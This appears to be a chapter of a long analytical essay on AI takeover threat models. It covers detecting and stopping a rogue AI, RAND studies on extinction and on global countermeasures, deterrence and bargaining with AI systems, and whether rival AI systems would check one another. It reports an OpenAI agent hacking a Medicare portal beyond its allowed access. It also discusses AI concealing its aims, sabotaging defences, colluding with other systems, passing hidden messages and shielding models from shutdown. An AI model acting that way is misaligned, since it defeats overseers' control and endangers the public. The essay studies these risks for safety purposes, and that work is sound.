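The best case for humanity, which titotal describes, is that people discover a rogue AI early. The world's armed forces could then combine against it while it still relies on humans for electricity and servers.

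People can't count on early discovery, because a capable system might stay hidden until it was sure of winning, as one of titotal's readers objected. But to stay hidden, the system would already have to be good at concealing its aims, which is one skill among many. If machine abilities stay as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, a system might turn against people before it could reliably hide that it had. Waiting would also be risky for the system, because its developers might replace it with a newer model or investigators might uncover its plan. If the chance of discovery were 5 percent each month, the plan would have a 54 percent chance of staying secret for one year and a 29 percent chance for two.

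People can also be slow to notice something in their own records. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament.

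| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
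| 19 September | The prime minister's office and senior cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. This shows that a company can reconstruct what an agent did, but not that it can do so in time. The 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 28.7 hours, so a similar team could have completed about seventy projects of that size before OpenAI sent its email.

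Some of the delay is easy to fix. New Australian laws planned for 2027 may require AI companies to report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. A duty to report could remove most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it would do less about the 54 days before that, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't found.

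### Agreeing on a response

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes four runs of an exercise on how officials might respond to an attack by a rogue AI. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents. In the scenario, AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies.

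Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. This could be a serious problem in a real attack. Retaliating against China might seem reasonable if China were responsible, but after an attack by a rogue AI it would make an enemy of a country whose help the United States needed, and leave any copies of the AI in Chinese data centres running.

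Many participants also thought existing capabilities were too weak to counter such an attack. If a rogue AI was behind it, they thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. They wanted faster ways to analyse attacks, infrastructure that could withstand them, and a detailed plan written before any crisis.

We can't know what real governments would do from four runs of an exercise about the American government. The exercise may also make agreement look easier than it would be, because the participants knew from the start that an attack was under way. A system that had not yet attacked might be earning money for its owners and doing useful work for officials, who would have reasons to doubt the warnings.

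### What a system depends on

People have a means of stopping AI because it needs things that they supply.

| What the system needs | How soon losing it would matter | What would weaken the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hours or days, once backup power runs out | Power stations that run without human staff |
| Data centres | At once, for copies running there | Copies in many other places |
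| New chips | Years | Automated mines and chip factories |
| Human labour | Days to months, as equipment breaks down | Capable robots, or people willing to work for the system |

Chips are the hardest to replace. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and the factories that use those machines depend on suppliers in many countries. No AI system today could keep this industry going by itself. But cutting off new chips would weaken a system slowly. If 10 percent of its working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59 percent would still be working after five years.

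Automation reduces these dependencies one at a time, and companies have commercial reasons to pursue it. A firm might build robots to repair servers in order to save on wages, but the robots would also make the servers less dependent on people. Meanwhile, people come to depend more on AI. Cutting the power to a data centre that runs only the hostile system is an easy decision, but it becomes much harder if hospitals and banks also use the data centre.

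A system could also use human workers instead of replacing them, by paying them or by giving some people power over others, as the Spaniards did in Mexico. The need for workers is therefore a good reason to doubt that a system would kill everyone soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could take control. It could overpower people by permanently shutting them out of decisions while still relying on them to repair its power lines.

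### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, led a study of whether AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would want to. He describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

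They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They considered engineered disease a plausible threat, but an illness that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A few thousand might be enough for the species to recover, so an attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but deliberately releasing much more powerful greenhouse gases could.

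An AI would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without human support

The team thought an AI missing any of these would fail, but that developers might plausibly create one with all four, perhaps by accident. Defenders would therefore need to deny a system only one of the four.

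The study is less reassuring about loss of control, because extinction is a much stricter test than defeat. If a war with a machine left only 800,000 scattered survivors, humanity would certainly have lost. The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory replies in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI that had taken control could take as long as it liked to kill the remaining people. That is a good objection to treating scattered survivors as a lasting protection, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the step people would be trying to prevent.

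### Stopping a system that has already spread

In a second RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do about a rogue AI that was already running, or about to run, all over the world. He considers only measures that could have a worldwide effect and that the US might be able to take quickly and alone, and he lists what would have to be true for each to work.

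| Option | What would have to be true | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | The pulse hurts the AI more than it hurts people, and no nuclear power retaliates | Damage to power grids and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | The US can control many organisations at once, including foreign ones, and the AI can't find other routes | Disruption to finance, public safety and essential services |
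| Releasing AI tools to compete with the rogue AI for computers, or to delete it | The tools are strong enough to win and stay under human control | The tools might become a second threat |

The pulse's effect on the most important targets would be the hardest to predict. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside it tenfold, and large computing centres may offer similar protection. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other countries could easily mistake these for the start of a nuclear war. The explosions would also destroy equipment that people would need to fight the AI if it recovered first.

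The internet has no single off switch. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic would be quicker than cutting cables, but a capable AI might manage without those systems. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to organise the work.

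Vermeer thinks AI tools look more promising, though they are also the most speculative option. A tool might need so much independence to beat a rogue AI that people could no longer control it. Its main advantage would be that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power wherever it could get it. Vermeer doubts that even a combination of the options would be enough, but he suggests using AI tools to remove the rogue system, an internet shutdown to stop it spreading again, and pulses only as a last resort.

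These conclusions apply to a late stage. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks authorities would probably prefer if they could identify specific targets. The study therefore shows that the known ways to stop a rogue AI become much worse once it has spread, not that people have no way to stop one. That makes W, the time available, more important than the number of weapons people have. If a system ran in ten places and doubled that number every week, it would be in about 82,000 places after 13 weeks, the time it took for news of the Medicare breach to reach the prime minister's office.

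### Defences that protect everyone

People could also prepare defences that don't depend on identifying the attacker. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He is responding to the version of Kokotajlo's scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the same technology cures cancer. He wants to "armor the sheep", making people and systems harder to harm, instead of relying on one powerful authority to find every threat.

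His clearest example is airborne disease. Epidemiologists describe a disease by the average number of people each patient would infect if nobody were immune. An outbreak shrinks when this number falls below 1. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, that tests which quickly tell people they are infected could reduce it by a factor of 3, and that stronger immune defences could reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Together they would give

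4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Each person with measles, one of the most infectious diseases known, infects about 15 others. Dividing by 18 reduces that to 0.83, so the disease would die out. But this depends on nearly everyone having the protection. If the three factors were only 2, 2 and 1.25, the total reduction would be fivefold, and each measles patient would still infect three people. An engineered disease might also spread more easily than measles. Buterin therefore also wants monitoring that can detect genetic material from unknown viruses, so that a disease couldn't spread around the world unnoticed.

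He thinks software will eventually favour defenders too. If only attackers had superhuman programs for finding bugs, they would find many, but developers with similar programs could remove the bugs before releasing the software. He accepts that complicated products will always have some flaws, but thinks the small programs that protect essential systems could become extremely secure. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and can warn them of manipulation. At first, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some company staff to have them.

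Buterin says that these defences would work only if three things were true:

1. Local authorities, not the hostile AI's puppets, control physical security in much of the world.
2. The AI can't hack everyone's defences at once.
3. The AI doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Imperfect defences can deter an attack. Suppose an AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 80 and a failed attack at 0. It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 80 percent, so a defence that works one time in four would deter it. If the AI expects people to replace it soon and values its present position at only 20, a 21 percent chance of success would be enough to make it attack. Deterrence would therefore work better the more the AI valued its present position.

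Replying to Buterin in a discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defences. But he thought power would already be too concentrated by the time defences were needed. In his scenario, the company and the government trust the leading AI, nobody has learned how to make AI loyal to anyone, and a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. The hostile AI could also fund impressive defence projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. People would argue about whether its choices were suspicious, just as they argue about companies' choices now, and would not agree in time.

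The researcher Tom Davidson replied that installing equipment across the world takes years, so a six-month lead in software might not matter much. He also suggested that a company could test its AI for sabotage by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and asking human experts for their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of sabotage. Davidson doubted that companies would make this effort.

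Kokotajlo's objection about sabotage is strongest against defences that people would need AI to invent, such as a device that makes new medicines inside the body. It is much weaker against air filters, which people can install and test now. Filters would be useful anyway because they would also reduce ordinary infections. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that defences that could stop a superintelligence would also protect people from a government, company or criminal that controlled one.

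In the same discussion, Yudkowsky doubted that people would build such defences beforehand. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. The slow spread of an existing technology would support his point, but this is an argument about effort and money, both of which people can change.

### Bargaining with AI systems

Most conflicts between groups don't end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model from political science to ask whether people and AI systems could reach a deal instead. He limits the question to systems with roughly human levels of power, since a vastly stronger system would have almost no reason to bargain.

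In the model, two sides divide resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything that survives. When A has a probability *p* of winning and the war destroys a share *d*, the expected results are:

- A gets p × (1 − d)
- B gets (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If humans and an AI each have a 50 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of what they are fighting over, each can expect 40 percent of the original total from fighting. Any deal that gives each side more than that is better for both. But if each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent, and no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because nobody has fought an AI before, benchmark scores don't show who would win a war, and people may underestimate machines.

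Changes in power can cause a war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of winning this year but will have a 90 percent chance next year, and the results of a war this year last for both years. By fighting now, people can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each year, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, they can get at most everything this year and 0.28 next year, or 1.28 in total, because by then the AI could expect 0.72 from fighting and would not accept less. People would therefore do better to attack now, and an AI that saw this coming might attack first. A promise by the AI to share next year would solve the problem only if people could enforce it.

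AI systems may grow stronger with more computing power, gain new abilities suddenly, or improve themselves. A compromise over any of these would change the balance of power between the AI and people. If an AI agreed to let people switch it off, for example, it would give up much of its power to enforce the rest of the deal.

A war might also be hard to limit once it began. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies hold back by recognising obvious stopping points, such as a river, a border or the line between ordinary and nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a simple game. The first number in each cell is the row player's result.

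| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Fight a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but holding back makes sense for each side only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Shared stopping points make it easier to believe that the other side will hold back. Many of these would be missing in a war with AI, which has no civilians or cities of its own to protect. Its data centres may also be inside human cities, so people might not be able to attack it without harming other people.

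### Rights as a reason for peace

Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and creating more points of similarity between people and machines. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect, and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose another route, giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Goldstein explains that this would encourage trade, and trading partners may have less reason to fight. In his model, war would destroy more if there were more trade. If a war destroyed half of all resources instead of a fifth, two sides that each believed they had a 70 percent chance of winning would each expect to gain only 0.35 of the original total by fighting.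 That would leave 0.3 to divide between them, so a deal would be possible again.

Giving AI systems property rights is a reasonable way to reduce conflict with those that need what people produce. It becomes less effective as the systems learn to do everything for themselves. If a system had a 90 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 5 percent of the resources, it could expect to gain 85.5 percent of them by fighting, and would want at least that much in any deal. Property rights would also let a weaker system buy computers and services that increase its power. Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion of Buterin's essay, argues that people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, or trust any tools it gave them to check the deal. A legal right to keep its property would matter little to a system that strong, because no court could take the property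 away.

### Prevention and gradual progress

Because of these difficulties, some researchers conclude that people can resist a superintelligence only by preventing it from being built. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the world's present course will likely end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe systems. Vermeer also stresses prevention, because there may be no good way to stop a rogue AI that has spread, but he does not think this justifies stopping AI development altogether. He argues in *Scientific American* that people value AI's benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe.

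The main reply is that the case for stopping in advance assumes a sudden jump in capability. If machines improve gradually, weaker systems will cause smaller incidents first, and people can learn from those incidents and use slightly older AI to build defences. Gradual change also makes bargaining easier. Goldstein cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can often avoid war when power shifts smoothly, because they can keep adjusting the terms.

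Gradual progress would help only if people responded faster than the systems improved. The Medicare breach was a fairly harmless warning of the kind the reply predicts. It led to a government taskforce and plans for a law, but the law will not arrive until 2027, and a more capable generation of models may be released before then. A sudden jump in capability would make resistance much harder, but slow institutions could have the same effect even if progress were gradual.

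Prevention, like resistance, would require rival governments to agree and to notice cheating. But they would have better means of prevention, because advanced chips come from a few factories and inspectors can count them. Buterin is hopeful about defence but still supports slowing development to give people more time to prepare. He thinks an agreement on the most advanced hardware would be the least intrusive way to slow it, and that computer security technology could also help inspectors verify compliance. He worries most that armed forces would demand an exemption, which would leave the development he considers most dangerous outside the agreement.

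## Whether AI systems held by different people would check one another

If people had AI systems of their own, those systems could help them against a hostile one. In a *balance of systems*, several AI systems of similar strength belong to different people or states and check one another. If this worked, the adding argument's sum would hardly matter, because human minds would no longer need to match a machine.

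### The proposal

OpenAI started from a version of this idea. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) stated that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same sentence with the ending "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website does not include "safely".

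Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether their plan would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that humanity keeps its worst members in check because most people are good, and that similarly "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong. Elektor reports that Musk hoped people would come to think of AI as part of themselves, as they already do with email and phone apps.

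The AI scientist Yann LeCun has defended a similar idea for a decade. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a half-joking post from 2016 in which he suggested building a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy any malevolent general one. He reasoned that with equal computing power the narrow system would win, because it could devote all its resources to the fight while its opponent was also trying to take over the world. *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist* (Perrigo) records a serious version from 2024. LeCun said that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and smarter, better-behaved systems would defeat the bad one.

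Suppose a dozen companies and governments each had a capable AI system. A rogue system would face opponents that could think as fast as it did and use the same tactics. They would also have the support of people who owned the power stations and most of the world's computers, while the rogue system would have to steal or buy whatever it used. The loyal systems might not need to be as capable as the rogue one if, as titotal suggested, far greater resources could make up for the difference.

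The proposal depends on five premises:

1. The systems stay close enough in strength that none can defeat the rest.
2. A defender can stop an attacker of similar strength.
3. The systems do what their holders want.
4. They do not all fail together.
5. If the systems keep the peace with one another, people are safe too.

### How close the strongest systems are

Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have stayed within a few months of one another in AI development for the last couple of years.

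People outside those companies can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026. The gap is wider in some areas that would matter in a conflict. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that this gap was previously six to ten months.

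Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* found that open models lag by eight to ten months on private benchmarks, compared with four to six on public ones. Part of that difference may be because some of the outside companies that host open models for private testers run the models badly.

All these figures compare released models. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another, unreleased model that could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and open models trail the release by another four, outsiders using open models are eight months behind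 the company.

An eight-month lead does not give anyone control of the world today, but Cotra argues that the same lead would matter much more if AI sped up AI research. Open models are four months, or 8 points, behind, so progress is about 2 points a month. At ten times that rate, a four-month lead would be 80 points, four times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nobody knows whether progress will speed up that much, and limited computing power or slow experiments could prevent it. Premise 1 is therefore roughly true of released models now, but could stop being true quickly.

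titotal's point about resources helps most against a system that has escaped and has to take computers where it can find them. It helps much less if the rogue system is running inside the leading company, because people with weaker models usually have fewer computers as well.

Holders can also lose access to systems they only rent. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* describes several models that companies released in 2026 only to selected organisations, and reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its Fable and Mythos models. A country that relied on such a model for its defence would also rely on the American government. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so open models fit the proposal better, even though they lag behind closed ones.

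### Attack and defence at equal strength

Cotra compares AI defence to the police needing cars once criminals have them. Developers already need AI to find software flaws before attackers do, and she expects auditors and armies to need it for similar reasons. But defenders with the same AI as their attackers could still fail to stop them.

LeCun's argument for the narrow defender assumes that the defender knows what to attack. But usually an attacker chooses the target and the moment, and a defender has to protect everything. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and the defender's system finds and fixes 95. If the attacker's system has a 30 percent chance of finding each of the remaining five, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. The defender would have to fix 99 flaws to lower that chance to 30 percent.

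Defenders can also find a flaw first and still fail to protect users in time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the web browser Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes in their code but had not yet sent them to users. A cleverer defender would not have helped, because the delay was in delivering the fixes. Developers could shorten that delay, so this advantage for attackers is not permanent.

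Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an open model to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

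The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with the strongest systems to prepare by fixing flaws before everyone else has similar tools. This is sensible, but it works against the balance proposal, because defenders have this time only while they are ahead, and they have less of it the closer premise 1 is to being true.

In other fields, defenders may be unable to respond in time. Slate Star Codex describes a hypothetical nuclear bomb that anyone could build from car parts, and whose most common malfunction is to explode during assembly and destroy half the world. Giving every household the instructions would prevent any country from monopolising the bomb but would not protect anyone from it. An engineered disease might be similar unless people had already installed defences such as Buterin's air filters. So whether premise 2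 holds depends on the weapon and on what defences people have built before anyone uses it.

### Whose side the systems are on

In his interview with Perrigo, LeCun said that AI systems would be subservient to people because people set their goals. Slate Star Codex argues that asking what happens if a "Dr. Evil" controls the first superintelligence assumes too much, because usable control by anyone, even a villain, would be more than we have any right to expect. The essay's larger concern is a race between "Dr. Good", who tests a system for years, and "Dr. Amoral", who switches it on at once, since publishing the research lets the most careless person set the pace.

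OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, accepted part of this. In an email that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he wrote that if capability jumped suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal did so against the wishes of the company it belonged to, so premise 3 already fails sometimes. That failure was small, and other people's systems could in principle have caught it. A balance can survive some failures of this kind as long as most systems do what their holders want.

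Perfect obedience would create a different problem, because some holders want to do harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that open-weight models spread power and help safety researchers, including his own group. But bad actors can remove the safeguards, and he notes that a few people might want to see humanity disappear. LeCun answered that good AI would stop such people, as the police do. Perrigo objected that the police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. However, the police can usually call on much greater force than any criminal has, so the comparison supports giving lawful authorities the strongest systems and offers little support for a balance between equals.

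### Shared flaws

AI systems held by different people could fail to check one another if they share a flaw. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several safeguards fail together for this reason. In 2011, for example, a single tsunami disabled nearly all of the many backup generators at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant.

Suppose five AI systems guard against a catastrophe, and any one of them can prevent it. Each fails 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all five share a flaw that makes them fail. The probability that all five fail is then at least 5 percent, about 5,000 times higher. Adding five more systems with the same flaw would barely lower that probability.

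The effect reverses if one rogue system is enough to do the harm. If five independent systems each have a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. With fifty, it is more than 99 percent. The table keeps each system's chance at 10 percent and changes only how much the five have in common.

| Outcome among five systems | Independent failures | 5% chance of a shared flaw | Identical systems |
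|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 41% | 27.5% | 10% |
| Most of them fail | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All of them fail | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

Diversity therefore protects people against dangers that a majority of loyal systems can contain, such as most fraud and hacking, but it increases the danger where a single failure is irreversible. Which row of the table applies depends on premise 2, so nobody can say whether more systems would be safer without knowing how well defence works.

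Current AI systems are less diverse than one would expect from their number. In an interview published by Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top models, there are "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. Even those ten would have learned from much of the same text by similar methods. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) suggests that AI systems could become more alike by directly exchanging parts of what they have learned, as bacteria swap genes.

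Open models would not automatically make AI systems independent enough to check one another. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reproduces a speech in which LeCun promotes Project Tapestry, an effort to train one shared model that each country could adapt to its own languages and values. LeCun wants a wide variety of AI assistants for the same reason that people need a varied press. The adapted versions could well disagree about politics, but they might all inherit a hidden flaw in the shared model. To have independent systems, some countries would have to train their own models from scratch, which most cannot afford.

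### Why rival systems might collude

Even systems with different flaws could deliberately fail together. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky says the balance proposal reasonably addresses many horror stories about military technology, but doesn't help if AI systems collectively have different goals from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. We would then have to compare all the AI systems with all the people. He also likens the systems to a population before a revolution, which mostly behaves until it sees a real chance to win. Years of peaceful competition would therefore not prove that the systems would stay on their holders' sides.

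*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares having AIs check one another to a city of warring sociopaths nominally governed by a few children. The children can pay informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI monitor must be clever enough to see through every trick but not so clever that it becomes dangerous itself.

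The researcher Wei Dai has argued that AI systems might cooperate far more easily than people do. People can't read one another's minds, so they spend a great deal on contracts, courts and supervision. Two AI systems might inspect each other's code, or build a joint successor that weights their goals by their share of power, such as 60 to 40, so that neither would have to trust the other afterwards. This requires the systems to verify the successor's goals, which people cannot yet do for any large model.

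*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* accepts such possibilities but argues that collusion does not depend on them. Rival powers often combine against weaker groups because they can negotiate with each other much faster than the weaker groups can negotiate with either. The essay imagines a tribal leader trying to play two colonial nations off against each other. The leader meets each side occasionally and understands little of their history, while the two nations talk constantly. They learn of the scheme and use it to bargain with each other, until one makes the other a better offer than the leader could.

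The usual historical comparison is with the colonization of Africa. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that had fought one another for centuries agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. When the same powers went to war in 1914, they fought in Africa too. Neither peace nor war between these powers protected Africans, which counts heavily against premise 5. But the colonial powers were groups of people who had their own interests long before they reached Africa, whereas developers choose what AI systems are trained to do and whether they can talk to each other.

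Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology, bases his reply on that difference. He argues that collusion results from particular conditions, which people can avoid creating. They can use systems with different training and knowledge, give each a limited task, restrict communication between them, and stop them from keeping memories from one task to the next. A system that checks one design and then ends has little chance to make a deal and no chance to benefit from one later. This is a good answer for checking designs or computer code, but a weaker one for the long-running agents that companies are now connecting to one another, which are useful because they remember and communicate.

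Differing goals may also divide the systems. A commenter on the *Common-Sense Case* argues that systems at least partly aligned with people would naturally form a coalition around human interests, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War, and that the misaligned ones would have to form a counter-coalition. The first coalition could work if enough systems were partly aligned. Among systems that cared nothing for people, different goals would be less of an obstacle to cooperation, because rivals can divide what they win. The reasons a bargain between people and AI is possible also apply between AI systems.

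Rewards for reporting plots are more promising than the story of the treasure chest suggests, at least early on. Suppose a successful plot would be worth 100 to a system, a failed plot would be worth nothing, and the reward for reporting it would be worth 10. Reporting is the better choice as long as the plot has less than a 10 percent chance of success. If the chance rose to 50 percent, the reward would have to be worth more than half of what the system could take by force, and the system would have to believe that people would deliver the reward.

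Large plots are also harder to keep secret. If each member independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting, a plot between two systems stays secret 81 percent of the time, and one between twenty only 12 percent. But copies of one model might all report or all stay silent, so their similarity makes collusion easier as well as making shared flaws more likely. In experiments, current models could pass each other hidden messages and sometimes acted to protect other models from shutdown.

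Collusion is therefore a serious possibility, but not certain. People have the best chance of preventing it while the systems are too weak to overpower humanity and do not yet depend on one another. At that stage, people also have the least need for the systems to check one another.

### Deterrence between states

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a balance in which governments, rather than AI systems, check one another. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert hacking, go on to open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. The expectation of sabotage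 would deter every state from seeking such a lead.

Unlike a balance of AI systems, the proposal could work even if every system were untrustworthy. It might also slow the projects most likely to produce a system that nobody controls. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested making the arrangement more stable by agreeing in advance on how conflicts would escalate, building large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

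Critics answer that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. A nuclear power can retaliate after a visible attack, but a state trying to stop an AI project has to act before the project succeeds, and may not know how close it is. If rivals had a 60 percent chance of noticing in time and, if they did, a 70 percent chance of sabotaging the project, they would stop only 42 percent of attempts. A government that expected success to let it dominate its rivals might accept those odds. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a better training method can be stored in a few files. Nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

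Talks between the United States and China have begun to address some of these problems. According to Axios, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The US treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, though Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

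An incident channel could help officials work out who was to blame in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, but it would not let either country see what the other was training. Cotra also describes a danger that no agreement between the governments would remove. If both armed forces came to depend on secretly hostile AI systems, those systems could cooperate against both governments, even if the systems had different goals.

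### One holder above the rest

The fear that one organisation would dominate AI predates OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Eleven years later, Cotra has the same worry about whichever company leads when AI takes over AI research. If that company's system became far stronger than all the others, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The company could keep the system to itself, or sell it to the government after secretly training it to obey the chief executive. Cotra compares the second case to a government run by foreign double agents.

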